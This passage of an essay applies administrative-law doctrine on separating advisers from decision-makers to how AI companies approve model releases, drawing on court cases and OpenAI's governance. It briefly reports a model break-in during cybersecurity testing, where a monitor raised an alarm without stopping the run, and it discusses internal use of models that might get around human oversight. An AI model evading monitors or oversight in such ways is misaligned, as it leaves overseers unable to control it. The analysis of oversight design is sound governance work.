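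Promotion causes a similar difficulty, and it must come up often in a fast-growing company. Manuel Cohen directed a division of the Securities and Exchange Commission that brought charges against the firm Amos Treat. He then became a commissioner and took part in a ruling in the same case. In 1962 a federal appeals court disqualified him, although Congress had exempted agency members from the rule. Rotunda notes that later courts narrowed the decision. One court refused to let a party demand more evidence once a commissioner had sworn that he took no part in the earlier work.

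Supervisors are harder to classify. *Separation of Functions at the FERC* discusses a 1984 reorganisation at the energy commission. Before it, a separate office drafted the commission's decisions, and within the legal office only the general counsel supervised both the trial lawyers and the lawyers who advised the commission. The reorganisation put the trial lawyers and the lawyers who drafted decisions under the same associate general counsels. The general counsel had so many cases that few details of any of them reached him, but the associates would probably direct the difficult ones themselves.

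Courts have disagreed about whether an official who supervised the prosecution of a case may later help decide it. In 1958 one court disqualified the Post Office's top lawyer from deciding an appeal because he had supervised the attorney who prosecuted the case, though he had apparently taken no part in it himself. Other judges have wanted evidence of personal involvement. They have also disagreed about whether a supervisor who only signs a brief should be disqualified.

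The reporting lines at OpenAI since July 2026 raise the same question. Mia Glaese supervises both research and safety, and the leader for biology and chemistry may run both the tests and the safeguards in that field. By the FERC article's reasoning, the biology and chemistry leader is the greater concern, because someone who directs the work day to day has more to defend than someone who receives a summary of it. Glaese's position would still be a problem under a strict reading of the supervision rule, since she could influence the careers of any reviewers who reported to her.

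### Earlier involvement by a judge

In *In re Murchison* (1955), the Supreme Court overturned two contempt convictions on constitutional grounds because the same judge had brought and tried the charges. A Michigan law let the judge act as a "one-man grand jury" and question witnesses in secret. He charged one witness with contempt for lying and another for refusing to answer, then tried and convicted both. The Court reasoned that he could not be wholly disinterested in charges he had brought, and that the defence had no way to test the impressions he had formed in the secret session.

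The Court decided *Murchison* two weeks before *Marcello*. The two decisions are consistent if the constitutional limits are stricter for a person who judges his own accusation than for one whose boss runs the investigations. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Court confirmed that an agency may investigate and judge the same matter without automatically breaching due process.

In *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016), the US Supreme Court ruled that a judge should have stepped aside from a case he had earlier been involved in as a prosecutor. As Philadelphia's district attorney in the 1980s, Ronald Castille approved his office's request to seek the death penalty for Terrance Williams. Nearly thirty years later, as chief justice of Pennsylvania, he joined his colleagues in reinstating Williams's death sentence after a lower court had set it aside. The US Supreme Court found too great a risk of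 bias when a judge has had a significant, personal role as a prosecutor in a critical decision in the same case.

The Supreme Court ruled against Pennsylvania even though the other judges had agreed with Castille and his vote had not changed the result. Judges deliberate in private, and a colleague with a conflict may have persuaded the others. The same concern applies to a committee like the Safety Advisory Group. A member who had built the safeguard under review would be only one voice among several, but would probably know the most about it, and the others would listen.

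The requirement of a critical decision also sensibly limits which advisers are disqualified. Safety specialists answer dozens of small questions for product teams, and if each answer disqualified them, there would soon be nobody left to review anything. Choosing a filter's pass mark or signing off its design is a stronger reason for disqualification, because the adviser would then have to admit a mistake in order to recommend against release.

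### Two lawyers from the same office

AI safety staff usually work for the same employer as the people they review and may sit near them. A close legal parallel is a government law office that advises a board and also argues cases before it. California's courts have spent years examining this arrangement.

In *Howitt v. Superior Court* (1992), a deputy sheriff took an employment dispute to a county appeals board. One lawyer from the county counsel's office was to argue against him while another advised the board. The Court of Appeal was willing to allow this if the office could prove that it had effective screening, so that the lawyer advising the board had no improper contact with the one arguing before it. Putting the burden of proof on the office was fair, since the deputy could hardly know what the two lawyers said to each other in private.

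In *Quintero v. City of Santa Ana* (2003), the Court of Appeal held that a dismissed jail employee had an unfair hearing before the city's personnel board because the lawyer defending the dismissal had also worked for the board on other matters. The court reasoned that board members who were used to relying on the lawyer's advice would naturally give more weight to his arguments, and it did not require proof that they had done so.

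The California Supreme Court took a less strict view in *Morongo Band of Mission Indians v. State Water Resources Control Board* (2009). The water board's enforcement staff wanted to revoke the tribe's licence to take water from certain streams, and their lawyer was also advising the board on an unrelated matter. The board had separated its enforcement team from its advisers for the tribe's case. The court held that this separation was enough unless the tribe could show actual bias, or special circumstances that made bias too likely. It disapproved of *Quintero* to the extent that it could be read as an automatic ban.

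Minnesota's normal practice is much the same, though its judges sound stricter. According to William Mitchell College of Law's *Combination of Investigatory and Adjudicative Functions* (2015), the state's court of appeals has warned that an agency's advocate creates an appearance of bias by taking even a minimal part in the agency's decision. So in a licensing case, one assistant attorney general commonly represents the agency's staff while another advises the board or commissioner, though both work for the attorney general. After a challenge to this arrangement in 1998, the court declined to change it without evidence of improper conduct or actual bias.

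The California cases therefore depend on whether an office actually screened its staff in the matter at hand. A policy or different job titles are not enough, but the office does not have to split in two. To pass such a test, a company would name one person to help the product team and another to help the approvers, forbid them from discussing the launch privately, and make sure that neither supervised the other. It would also keep records to prove all this later.

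*Morongo* offers AI companies less reassurance than it seems to, because their launches are seldom unrelated. Someone who built a filter that the company reuses has a stake in each later launch. The habit of trust that worried the court in *Quintero* is probably also stronger in a small technical field. If the advisory group relies on the same biology specialist for nine launches, it will struggle to treat that person as just another witness at the tenth. Screening launch by launch would work better with some rotation of advisers, so that approvers did not always get private advice from the same person.

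### Who counts as an adversary

Michael Asimow, a law professor, gave the fullest theory of the rule in *When the Curtain Falls*, a report he wrote for the Administrative Conference of the United States and published as an article in 1981. It deals with the period after a hearing, when agency heads turn to their staff for help with the decision because they cannot master a long technical record alone. Asimow proposed barring staff who had played an adversary role in the case from advising, while leaving other staff free to do so.

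Having advocated for a launch is a better reason to keep a specialist out of approval than having advised on it. A specialist who told a product team six months ago that a feature looked dangerous has not necessarily taken a side in the launch, but one who designed the safeguard, chose the evidence for it and drafted the argument that it was sufficient clearly has. A company could let the first specialist advise the approvers and treat the second as an adversary. It would then lose less expertise than if it banned everyone who had ever spoken to the product team.

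*Separation of Functions at the FERC* reports that Asimow also thought someone who signed a document without playing a serious part in preparing or reviewing it should not lose the right to advise. He still recommended that agencies avoid such signatures because they look unfair. The article adds a practical reason, which is that outsiders cannot tell what a signature means without questioning the person who signed. Launch documents at AI companies may carry a long list of approvals, so it would help to record what each person actually checked.

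The rule is harder to apply to testers who try to break a model. The law treats investigators as adversaries, so a strict copy of the rule would also stop these testers from advising the approvers in private. A company that worries mainly about leniency might prefer to bar only the builders and let the testers advise. An agency could not defend that arrangement to the party it was accusing, but a company probably could defend it to its product teams, because it does not owe them a fair trial. Those teams might still start to withhold information from testers who advised the chief executive in private.

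The legal argument also has a gap, because judges have mostly inferred the "will to win" from experience and common sense, without measuring how much a person's earlier work changes a later decision. Rotunda still gives a reason to take the will to win seriously. He distinguishes it from bribery or the hope of a job in the regulated industry, and worries that an official who escapes those influences may still be "captured by his own thinking". He considers this harder to control than a financial interest. A company that asks its reviewers to disclose their shares will still not learn about assumptions they do not know they have made.

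### The argument applied to AI companies

Few people have proposed a full version of section 554(d) for AI companies. Several proposals do contain part of it.

The three lines model, which banks and many other large companies use, divides risk work among three groups. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* adapts the model to AI developers. Research and product teams create the risks and manage them day to day. Risk managers, compliance staff and similar specialists advise and challenge those teams. Internal auditors, who are independent of management, check the work of both groups and report to the board.

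This supports separating the people who build a product from the people who challenge it. OpenAI has not kept the two apart, since Johannes Heidecke's job as head of safety systems covered both building safeguards and testing them.

But the three lines model also has the same specialists both advise teams and challenge them, so much of the double role remains. A risk manager who spends the spring helping a team meet a standard may be reluctant to say in the summer that the team has failed. Companies could deal with this as California's law offices do, by assigning one specialist to help with a launch and another to challenge it. The model's wide use shows that large organisations can work with it, but there is much less direct evidence that it prevents disasters.

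Stix, Pistillo and colleagues wrote *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) at Apollo Research, one of the four organisations that OpenAI later let in to assess its models. The paper makes a proposal for models that a company uses only internally. The authors expect the most capable systems to appear first inside the companies that build them, and perhaps never to reach the public. These systems might have fewer safeguards than public ones and wide access to the company's own research. In April 2025 the authors found that nobody appeared to be governing this kind of use.

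Stix and colleagues recommend that a company set up an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board. Together these would supervise decisions about internal use and enforce the company's safety framework and its rules on who may use a system, using technical monitoring and human review. They compare their overall plan to slices of Swiss cheese, in which each layer has holes but a threat has to pass through all of them.

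A team that handles daily requests to use a model will learn a great deal about it, but will also get used to approving them. A separate board can review the pattern of approvals while being less attached to each earlier decision. But if the board learns only what the team chooses to report, the proposal shares a weakness with OpenAI's present system. The board would be more clearly separate from the team if it had its own technical adviser who had not worked on the approvals under review.

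Internal use also lacks the obvious decision point that a public launch provides. Employees may start using a model for small tasks and gradually give it more access, without anyone deciding to put it into service. Separation of functions applies to a defined case with a beginning and an end, so a company would have to create one, for example by requiring approval before a model may change the code that trains its successor.

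David Robinson made a broader argument when he resigned from OpenAI and published an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He had worked there for three and a half years and written the safety reports behind a dozen launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He had also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, according to 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese-language account of the essay.

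Robinson objects to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, looks for problems and improves its protections in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as systems become more capable. He wants AI companies to run more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" for releases, as quoted in Chen's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (2026).

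Robinson's examples include a failure of OpenAI's own defences after the break-in at Hugging Face. According to 新智元, a monitoring system raised an alarm but did not shut the model down, and somebody stopped the training run by hand two and a half hours later. Robinson also wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or preventing a reactor from melting down. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

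Redundancy is a good reason to separate advice from approval, though Robinson does not ask OpenAI to do so. A second check adds little if it fails whenever the first one does. Suppose that two reviewers each miss a certain kind of flaw one time in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it about one time in a hundred. If the second reviewer helped to build the safeguard and overlooks half of what the first overlooks, the flaw will get through one time in twenty. If they share every blind spot, it will get through one time in ten, and the second review will add nothing. These numbers are invented, but they show why the number of signatures on a launch document is a poor measure of how safe the launch is. Even with separation, the reviewers' mistakes would still be partly related, since colleagues at one company tend to share training, tools and assumptions.

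Other parts of the essay fit this position less well. Robinson told NPR that the "culture is broken" at OpenAI (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*), and a new rule about who may brief the chief executive would not fix that. He also thinks the pressure for change has to come from outside, because people who are always sprinting towards the next launch rarely have time to consider large changes. If he is right about the sprinting, both advisers and approvers would still be rushed at a company that separated them but kept the same launch dates.

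## The case for letting the same experts advise and approve

The Administrative Procedure Act, which opponents of letting the same experts advise and approve cite, does not require separation of functions when a federal agency decides a first application for a licence. The agency's engineers can review the application and then advise the agency's heads about it in private. A model release resembles that decision much more than it resembles a prosecution, because a product team wants to do something new, nobody is accusing it of wrongdoing, and the approver has to predict whether the product will be safe enough. Supporters of combining the roles can therefore fairly ask why an AI company should be stricter than a federal agency.

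### Why Congress exempted first licences

The act treats making rules differently from deciding cases. A rule sets policy for the future, while a case usually depends on what somebody did. Shulman explains that Congress required separation for cases because it expected them to involve accusations and disputed evidence. An agency writing a rule relies more on general facts, which its own specialists often understand best. Congress thought agency heads would gain much, and lose nothing, by consulting those specialists in private.

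Granting a first licence seemed similar to making rules. Shulman gives the example of an airline that wants to fly a new route. The agency needs to know how many people travel between the two cities and which airlines already serve them. The airline and its rivals may agree on those facts and still disagree about how much competition is desirable, so the agency doesn't have to decide which witness is lying.

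The Senate Judiciary Committee adopted this reasoning in its 1945 report, which appears in the Department of Justice's *Administrative Procedure* (2014). It thought that an original application "may be much like rule making". An early draft had exempted every licence application, but the committee added the word "initial" because renewals often involve reviewing the licence holder's conduct.

The committee also told agencies not to use the exemption in cases that were accusatory in form and involved sharply disputed facts. Shulman takes "accusatory" to mean a charge that someone broke a law or rule. On that reading, a claim that the product team hid failed tests in breach of company policy would be accusatory, but even a heated argument about whether a filter works would not.

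The Attorney General's 1947 guidance extended the exemption to changes that a licence holder requests, but not to those the agency imposes. The table shows how these distinctions might apply to an AI company.

| Decision at an agency | Exempt from separation? | Nearest equivalent at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| First application | Yes, unless it is accusatory and the facts are sharply disputed | First release of a new model |
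| Change the licence holder asks for | Yes under the 1947 guidance, though courts have doubted it | The product team asks to add a feature or widen access |
| Renewal | No | Scheduled review of a model already in use |
| Change the agency imposes | No | Safety staff demand a stronger safeguard after release |
| Suspension or revocation | No | The company withdraws a model after an incident |

The second row is uncertain because of a 1957 case in which the owner of a gas pipeline wanted to switch it from natural gas to petroleum products. Nobody had accused the owner of anything, but a federal appeals court held that the request was not an application for an initial licence.

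Shulman considers several of these distinctions outdated. Suppose new test results convince nuclear regulators that a plant needs modifying. The exemption apparently covers the case if the owner agrees and applies for the change, but not if the owner refuses and the agency has to order it, although the engineering question is the same. He also thinks Congress underestimated how often a first licence would depend on disputed technical evidence. A model release can also depend on such evidence, since people may agree on the policy but disagree about whether a test was hard enough.

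### How agencies used the exemption

Most agencies that could have used the exemption chose not to. When Shulman surveyed them in 1981, only the Environmental Protection Agency made full use of it.

The Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed reactors before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), put the exemption in its rules in February 1956. That December, in its first contested reactor licence case, it decided to separate its staff anyway. The NRC's *A Study of the Separation of Functions and Ex Parte Rules* (1980) describes the arrangement. One group presented the staff's position at the hearing. The rest of the staff could advise the commissioners on the hearing record, but could not discuss with the first group what position it should take. They could still give that group facts and expert opinions, so the commission kept some of the benefit of shared expertise.

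The NRC later used the exemption only when nobody contested a licence. Probably the best-known argument for combined roles comes from the Three Mile Island inquiries, which complained that such rules cut commissioners off from their experts. The NRC's study, which Shulman prepared, was sceptical. One inquiry had listed seven specific communication failures, and the study found it unclear that the rules had caused any of them. In one case, a division had refused to take over responsibility for a plant from another division, and that refusal had little to do with who could advise on a licence.

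Other agencies gave up the exemption or lost it. The federal energy regulator dropped it in 1973. The Civil Aeronautics Board considered using it in 1978 but decided against it, partly because the public could not respond to advice that advocates gave in private. Congress barred the Federal Communications Commission from using it in 1961, although the same law was meant to speed up the agency's work and lifted a ban on commissioners consulting their own chief engineer. In 1980, committees in both houses of Congress proposed abolishing the exemption for most formal cases, but the bills died.

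Even the Environmental Protection Agency kept some separation. Its 1979 rules for water permits replaced the usual trial staff with a panel of experts, who would question witnesses, weigh the evidence and help with the first decision. If someone appealed, the head of the agency could take advice only from staff without a substantial earlier connection to the case. The agency wanted these advisers to take a "fresh look" at the evidence, although they could talk to anyone who had worked on the case. Shulman adds that the agency had never really used the panel system, so nobody could say how well it worked.

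This record only partly weakens the case for combined roles. Agencies that declined the exemption were mostly worried about fairness to applicants and their opponents, and an AI company does not owe its product teams that kind of fairness. But the Civil Aeronautics Board's reason does apply to a company, because colleagues there also cannot correct advice they don't hear.

Shulman also doubted that NRC staff could neutrally assess technical changes they had negotiated themselves. The staff examined an application before the hearing, negotiated changes with the applicant and then often argued strongly for the licence. Enabling work at an AI company follows much the same sequence of advice, changes and support for the launch.

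The exemption also covers only an agency's own staff. It lets them advise the agency's heads, but it never allowed the applicant's engineers to do so. Under a separate rule from 1976, once an agency has announced a formal hearing, people outside it may not privately discuss the merits with anyone who will help decide the case. The rule has no exception for first licences, and the NRC's study listed asking Congress to add one as an option for the agency.

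If the product team is treated as the applicant, a safety specialist could advise the team for months and later advise the approver. Once the formal review began, though, the specialist would have to stop discussing the merits privately with the team, which is an important limit. It would be a fairly small concession for a company and would leave most early advice untouched.

### What *Withrow v. Larkin* allows

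Congress chose to make the exemption, so it leaves open whether the Constitution requires more separation than the statute does. The best answer for people who favour combined roles is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975).

Duane Larkin was a Michigan doctor who also had a licence in Wisconsin, where he performed abortions at an office in Milwaukee. In June 1973 Wisconsin's medical examining board, made up of practising physicians, told him that it would investigate his conduct. Larkin and his lawyer could attend the board's closed hearing in July but could not question the witnesses. In September the board announced a second hearing to decide whether to suspend his licence. The allegations were that he had practised under another name, let an unlicensed doctor perform abortions, and split fees.

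A federal district court stopped the second hearing because the board would be ruling on charges from its own investigation. The board then formally found that Larkin had probably broken the law and sent its findings to the district attorney. A three-judge court ruled that the board could not constitutionally suspend a licence on charges it had investigated itself.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling, holding that investigating and deciding the same matter does not by itself violate due process. Anyone who objects must overcome "a presumption of honesty and integrity in those serving as adjudicators" and persuade the court that, on "a realistic appraisal of psychological tendencies and human weakness", the risk of bias is too high.

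The Court pointed out that judges often find enough evidence to issue an arrest warrant and later preside at the trial. The judge decides a different question each time, so acquitting the defendant does not mean that the warrant was a mistake. Likewise, the board could clear Larkin after hearing all the evidence without admitting that it had been wrong to suspect him.

The Court relied partly on an earlier case about the cement industry. Members of the Federal Trade Commission had investigated the industry's pricing and testified to Congress about whether it was legal, and at least some had said it was not. The Court still let them decide the case. The cement companies could present evidence and challenge the commission's view at the hearing, and the Court would not assume the members had closed their minds.

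Under *Withrow*, a party can still show unacceptable bias if a decision-maker has a financial interest in the result or has been the target of personal abuse by one of the parties. A court may also step in if the decision-maker's first view has made a fair second hearing impossible, or if the particular facts make the risk of bias intolerable, though the Court did not say how high that risk must be. Even so, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Accusers as Adjudicators in Agency Enforcement Proceedings* credits *Withrow* with largely establishing the view, accepted for decades, that agencies may combine investigating, charging and deciding.

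An AI company could cite *Withrow* to argue that ordinary prior involvement should not disqualify a reviewer. A specialist who studied a model in March and thought it dangerous can still change their mind in June. If companies disqualified everyone who had formed an early opinion, they would lose specialists who had studied the model.

However, the board members in *Withrow* were less involved in the case than many AI engineers would be. According to the board, an employee had gathered the evidence and a state lawyer had presented it, and Larkin did not deny this. The members had listened to the evidence but had not made anything they would later need to defend. After the district court's ruling, the board began assigning each investigation to a single member and keeping the others away from it, so a small group of doctors could evidently separate the roles when it had to.

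The presumption of honesty only determines who has to prove bias before a court will strike down a procedure. It is not a finding that people judge their own work well, and a company designing its own approval process does not have to make the same presumption.

### The argument from expertise

James Landis wrote the classic defence of combined roles in *The Administrative Process* (1938). He was dean of Harvard Law School. He also served on the Federal Trade Commission and chaired both the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Civil Aeronautics Board, according to Gordon's *Landis, James M. (1899–1964)*.

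Landis believed that agencies arose because courts could not do the work. A judge sees an industry only when somebody brings a lawsuit, and then only the part in dispute. An agency that supervises the industry every day learns how it operates, and can use what it learns in one task to do the next one better. Breaking up the agency would cut its decision-makers off from much of that knowledge.

Landis recognised that prosecutors who also judge could abuse their power, but he thought agencies could reduce the danger by dividing the work among their staff and making that staff more professional. His argument supports keeping both functions in one organisation, while allowing considerable separation between the people who perform them. An AI company that cited Landis to justify letting one engineer build, test and approve a safeguard would be going further than he did.

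Kenneth Culp Davis, whose treatise on administrative law the Court quoted in *Withrow*, thought a technical expert who had testified at a hearing should be free to advise the decision-maker afterwards. Agencies could already consult experts who had not testified, whom the other side had no chance to question. Davis argued that "the need here is not for protection against contamination" but for a proper chance to answer whatever the decision-maker considers.

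The best argument for using an involved expert at an AI company may be that the expert's views have already been tested. If a biology specialist has presented the evidence for a safeguard and answered hostile questions from outside testers, the approver knows where the specialist's views are weak. An uninvolved adviser may have equally strong opinions that nobody has examined. Shulman answers that a witness can be as committed as a lawyer, and perhaps more rigid, because the witness's views may come from years of experience. He would still let agencies take private advice from witnesses who had not joined the staff's advocacy team, provided the agencies watched for pressure from supervisors who had joined it.

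Davis did not extend this trust to committed advocates, writing that they play up the material on their own side and play down the rest. He also disliked asking agency staff to stay neutral, because he wanted them to fight for the public interest. His position would let a company consult many of its safety specialists in private, but it gives little support to a builder who has campaigned for a launch.

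The Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Manual*, the 1947 guidance on the Administrative Procedure Act, identifies a problem with separation that affects the most senior people. An agency's top lawyer has little to do with routine cases and could probably advise the agency on them, but those cases don't require the lawyer's help. In difficult, novel cases, the prosecuting staff will have consulted the lawyer extensively, so the lawyer cannot advise the agency when the advice would be most useful.

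A company's best expert on biological misuse would be in a similar position, since every team with a difficult launch will want that person's help. The manual suggested organising an agency so that its top lawyer had no responsibility for investigations or prosecutions. A company with several experts could keep one of them from advising teams. That is much harder with only one expert, and a company might reasonably prefer that person to help make the model safer during development rather than stay uninvolved until the release review.

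### The argument at AI companies

OpenAI's public statements contain much of the practical case for letting the same experts advise and approve, but the conclusion about who should approve a release is mostly an inference from those statements.

Early advice can change the model. OpenAI said it merged safety with research so that safety staff would be involved earlier. A specialist who joins during training can suggest different data, different tests or a narrower set of features, most of which would be hard to change a week before launch. If a company rewarded detachment above all, its most ambitious safety staff might avoid the early work where they could do the most good.

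The company may also have few people who understand the evidence. To judge a filter against biological misuse, an approver needs to know some biology, how users get around safeguards, and how this filter performed in testing. The people who know all three have probably worked on it. If they all step aside from the approval decision, the approver may have to rely on a written report by one of them. The builder would still shape the decision, but nobody could ask follow-up questions. An open meeting would help, though some of what an experienced engineer knows is hard to convey in a meeting.

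Serious problems can also appear before anyone asks for approval. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not captured, and the company paused access. Before restoring limited access, it used the failures to build new tests, improved the model's training, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and gave users more control.

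The people who investigated those failures probably knew better than anyone what the next tests should look for. OpenAI presented the episode as evidence for iterative deployment. A supporter of combined roles would add that the investigators should also help decide when to restore access. But the investigators would then be judging whether their own repairs were good enough, and the original tests had missed something important.

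The break-in during OpenAI's cybersecurity testing is an even stronger example of why timing matters. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company responded by tightening network access, permissions and the isolation of models across its research systems. Engineers make choices like these throughout development, and a committee that meets before launch cannot review them all. OpenAI also applies its Frontier Governance Framework to some models that only its own staff use, where the risk is that a model will get around human oversight.

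These examples are good evidence that a single approval before public release comes too late, but weaker evidence about who should give it. A company could require approval before it trains a model further, gives it network access or lets staff use it widely, and have someone uninvolved make each decision. Finding enough qualified people is difficult, because every extra approval needs a reviewer who has stayed out of the work.

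### One engineer, three decisions

A hypothetical engineer designs a misuse filter for a model that has reached OpenAI's High level in biology, writes the report on the filter's strength, and sits on the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not clearly rule out this arrangement.

Suppose first that the company has adopted the general rule of separation. Under *Grolier*, private knowledge of a case or a will to win is enough to disqualify someone, and the engineer probably has both. They know about early tests that are not in the report, and they have spent months trying to make the filter work. They can present the report at an open meeting and answer questions, but they cannot help write the recommendation or lobby colleagues in private.

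A defender of the engineer could object that the rule mentions only "investigative or prosecuting functions". Shulman concludes that these words do not cover staff who argue for a position when nobody is accused of wrongdoing. If he is right, the engineer could stay even without the licensing exemption. He acknowledges some evidence against this view. Congress denied the exemption to the communications regulator, which would have achieved little if the rule never applied to advocates in ordinary licensing cases. A company would do better to adopt the broader reading, because hardly any launch involves an accusation and the rule would almost never apply under the narrow one.

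Suppose the company also adopts the licensing exemption. The product team is asking for a new model's first release, and the main question is how the filter will perform. The engineer may join the group's private discussion and help make the recommendation. *Withrow* does not prevent this, because forming an opinion while working on a matter is not enough to prove bias.

Extra facts could change that result. If the engineer would receive a large bonus for launching in June, they would have a financial interest in the decision. If outside testers alleged that the engineer had broken company policy by leaving successful attacks out of the report, the case would be accusatory and the facts sharply disputed, so the exemption should not apply to that allegation. Shulman would treat the whole case as accusatory if the allegation were a significant part of it, because people who have been forced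 to take sides on one issue may struggle to stay impartial on the others.

The exemption also fits the engineer's role awkwardly. At a nuclear plant, the owner's engineers design the safety system and the regulator's engineers review it, but the engineer in this example has done both jobs. The exemption is a better fit for a safety specialist who reviewed the filter and asked for changes than for the person who built it.

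Three months after release, a user gets past the filter and obtains help it should have blocked. The company sets up a review and asks the engineer to join. The reviewers will decide whether the filter was good enough when the group recommended release, whether the report was accurate, and whether to withdraw the model.

The law is strictest when a review could lead to a model's withdrawal. Withdrawing a model resembles suspending a licence, so the exemption no longer applies. The review also examines past conduct and may find that someone broke the rules, which is the situation Congress had in mind when it required separation.

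*Withrow* does not help the engineer either. In a footnote, the Court distinguished Larkin's case from earlier ones holding that, when the law requires a review of an initial decision, someone other than the original decision-maker must carry it out. This engineer would have to admit a mistake to find the filter inadequate, whereas Wisconsin's board could clear Larkin without admitting one. The engineer should therefore give evidence to the review and help repair the filter, but other people should decide what went wrong.

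The engineer might reply that judges often rehear a case after a higher court reverses them, and that *Withrow* allows this. But by then another court has found the error. By the same reasoning, the engineer could return to advising on the filter once an independent review had established why it failed.

The next request is harder to classify. The product team asks to restore access with a repaired filter, which might be exempt because it looks like a change requested by a licence holder. The company also wants to use the filter in its next model, which looks like a first application. In both cases, the approver has to decide whether an earlier judgement about the filter still holds. As OpenAI reuses more of its safeguards, fewer of its releases will really be first applications, even if they are classified that way.

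## The case that internal separation cannot bind the head of the company

Suppose a company adopts every part of section 554(d). Its safety engineers never brief the approvers in private, its reviewers have their own manager, and it keeps a log of who advised on each safeguard. The reviewers recommend against releasing a model, and the chief executive releases it anyway.

People who would rely on outside authority argue that a chief executive can overrule safety reviewers whether the company separates safety advice from release approval or combines them. The chief executive can reject the reviewers' advice, move them under a different manager, cut their budget, dismiss them or rewrite the rules they apply. The reviewers know this, so the chief executive may never have to do any of it. For example, a reviewer who expects to lose an argument for delaying a release may ask for a small change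 instead.

OpenAI's chief executive has the formal power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group. It is hard to know how often such a power changes a decision, because companies rarely publicise these cases and a reviewer who withholds an objection leaves no record of it.

### The exemption for agency heads

American administrative law has the same gap for agency heads. Under section 554(d), separation of functions does not apply to "the agency or a member or members of the body comprising the agency". The members of a commission can therefore vote to bring a case and, after separate groups of staff have argued and heard it, decide the appeal themselves.

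Congress could hardly have avoided this exemption without breaking up the agencies. If voting to bring a case disqualified a commissioner from deciding it, a commission that voted unanimously would have nobody left to decide it. Later reformers accepted the exemption too. *Agency Separation of Functions* explains an amendment to a later reform bill that would have kept it.

Critics think the exemption defeats much of the rule's purpose. The Heritage Foundation's *It's Time for Federal Agency Enforcement Reform* welcomes separating ordinary staff, but compares an agency head who both brings and decides a case to a prosecutor "climbing into the jury box". *Political Review of Agency Adjudication and Recommendations for Reform* (Washington and Karukappadath, 2024) adds that some agencies are giving their political leaders more power, which leaves less authority and discretion to the judges who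 heard the evidence.

Andrew Vollmer, a former deputy general counsel of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), makes a narrower criticism in "Accusers as Adjudicators". He argues that *Williams v. Pennsylvania*, the case about the former district attorney, should override *Withrow* for individual agency heads. In his view, a commissioner who played a meaningful part in starting a case, for example by voting to approve the charges, should not help decide it.

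Vollmer thinks the SEC could operate under such a rule. He explains on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that the commissioners change over time, so some of those who decide a case will not have voted to bring it, and the quorum rules let the rest proceed without a disqualified colleague. He does not argue that *Williams* forbids an agency to charge and decide the same case. Elsewhere, though, he has urged Congress to consider abolishing the SEC's in-house proceedings, partly because courts generally treat the agency's factual findings as conclusive.

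Vollmer's rule would be difficult to copy at an AI company, which has only one chief executive. If that person had promised investors a launch by June and stepped aside, the decision would fall to a subordinate who knew what the boss wanted. The board is the only body inside the company that could decide instead, so its directors would need to be able to assess a safety report themselves or have staff who could do it for them.

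### Jury trials and removal at will

The U.S. Supreme Court has recently taken some decisions away from agency heads and made most of these officials easier to dismiss.

*SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) concerned George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager whom the SEC accused of misleading investors. The agency tried the case before its own judge and imposed a penalty of $300,000. According to FinRegRag's *Justice Thomas Questioned the Constitutionality of Administrative Enforcement Adjudications*, a federal appeals court found three constitutional faults in these proceedings. The Supreme Court ruled on only one, holding by six votes to three that when the SEC seeks civil penalties for fraud, the defendant has the right to a jury trial, so the agency must bring such cases in federal court.

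*Jarkesy* appeals to people who distrust internal separation because the Court sent the decision outside the agency without asking whether the SEC had screened its staff properly. But the ruling depends on a defendant's right to a jury, and it does not require one for every agency decision. A model release is more like an application to operate a power plant, which raises different legal questions from a penalty for fraud.

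The dispute in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) began in March 2025, when President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two remaining Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission. By law, a president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump alleged none of these, but told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

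On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled for Trump by six votes to three. It overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had allowed Congress to protect commissioners from dismissal. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the commission exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, investigates businesses, decides cases in-house and sues in federal court. He concluded that the president must be able to remove the people who exercise this power, because the Constitution gives it to the president.

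The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* predicts that the ruling will apply to most commissions with similar powers. The Court did not decide whether it applies to the Federal Reserve or to judges on specialised federal courts such as the Tax Court.

Before *Slaughter*, a commissioner who both brought and decided cases was at least hard to dismiss over how they decided a case. Now the president can dismiss that commissioner for any reason, while the staff below remain under the separation rule. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) summarises a related point from Justice Gorsuch's concurrence, that the decision leaves the agencies' large powers to make rules and decide cases intact and transfers them to the president.

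On the same day, the Court let Lisa Cook stay on the Federal Reserve's board while she challenged her dismissal. Trump had tried to remove her in August 2025, and the law protects governors from removal without cause. According to Ballotpedia, Roberts wrote for a five-justice majority that lifting the order keeping Cook in office "would turn for-cause protection into little more than at-will employment". The Court did not decide whether Trump had good cause.

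A company could learn from *Cook* how to write a promise of job security. If a chief executive may dismiss the head of safety only for misconduct, but also decides what counts as misconduct, the promise offers little protection. Someone else must judge the reason, and the head of safety should keep the job, or at least the vote on releases, until that person has decided. *Slaughter* does not prevent a company from doing this, because it concerns the powers of the US president.

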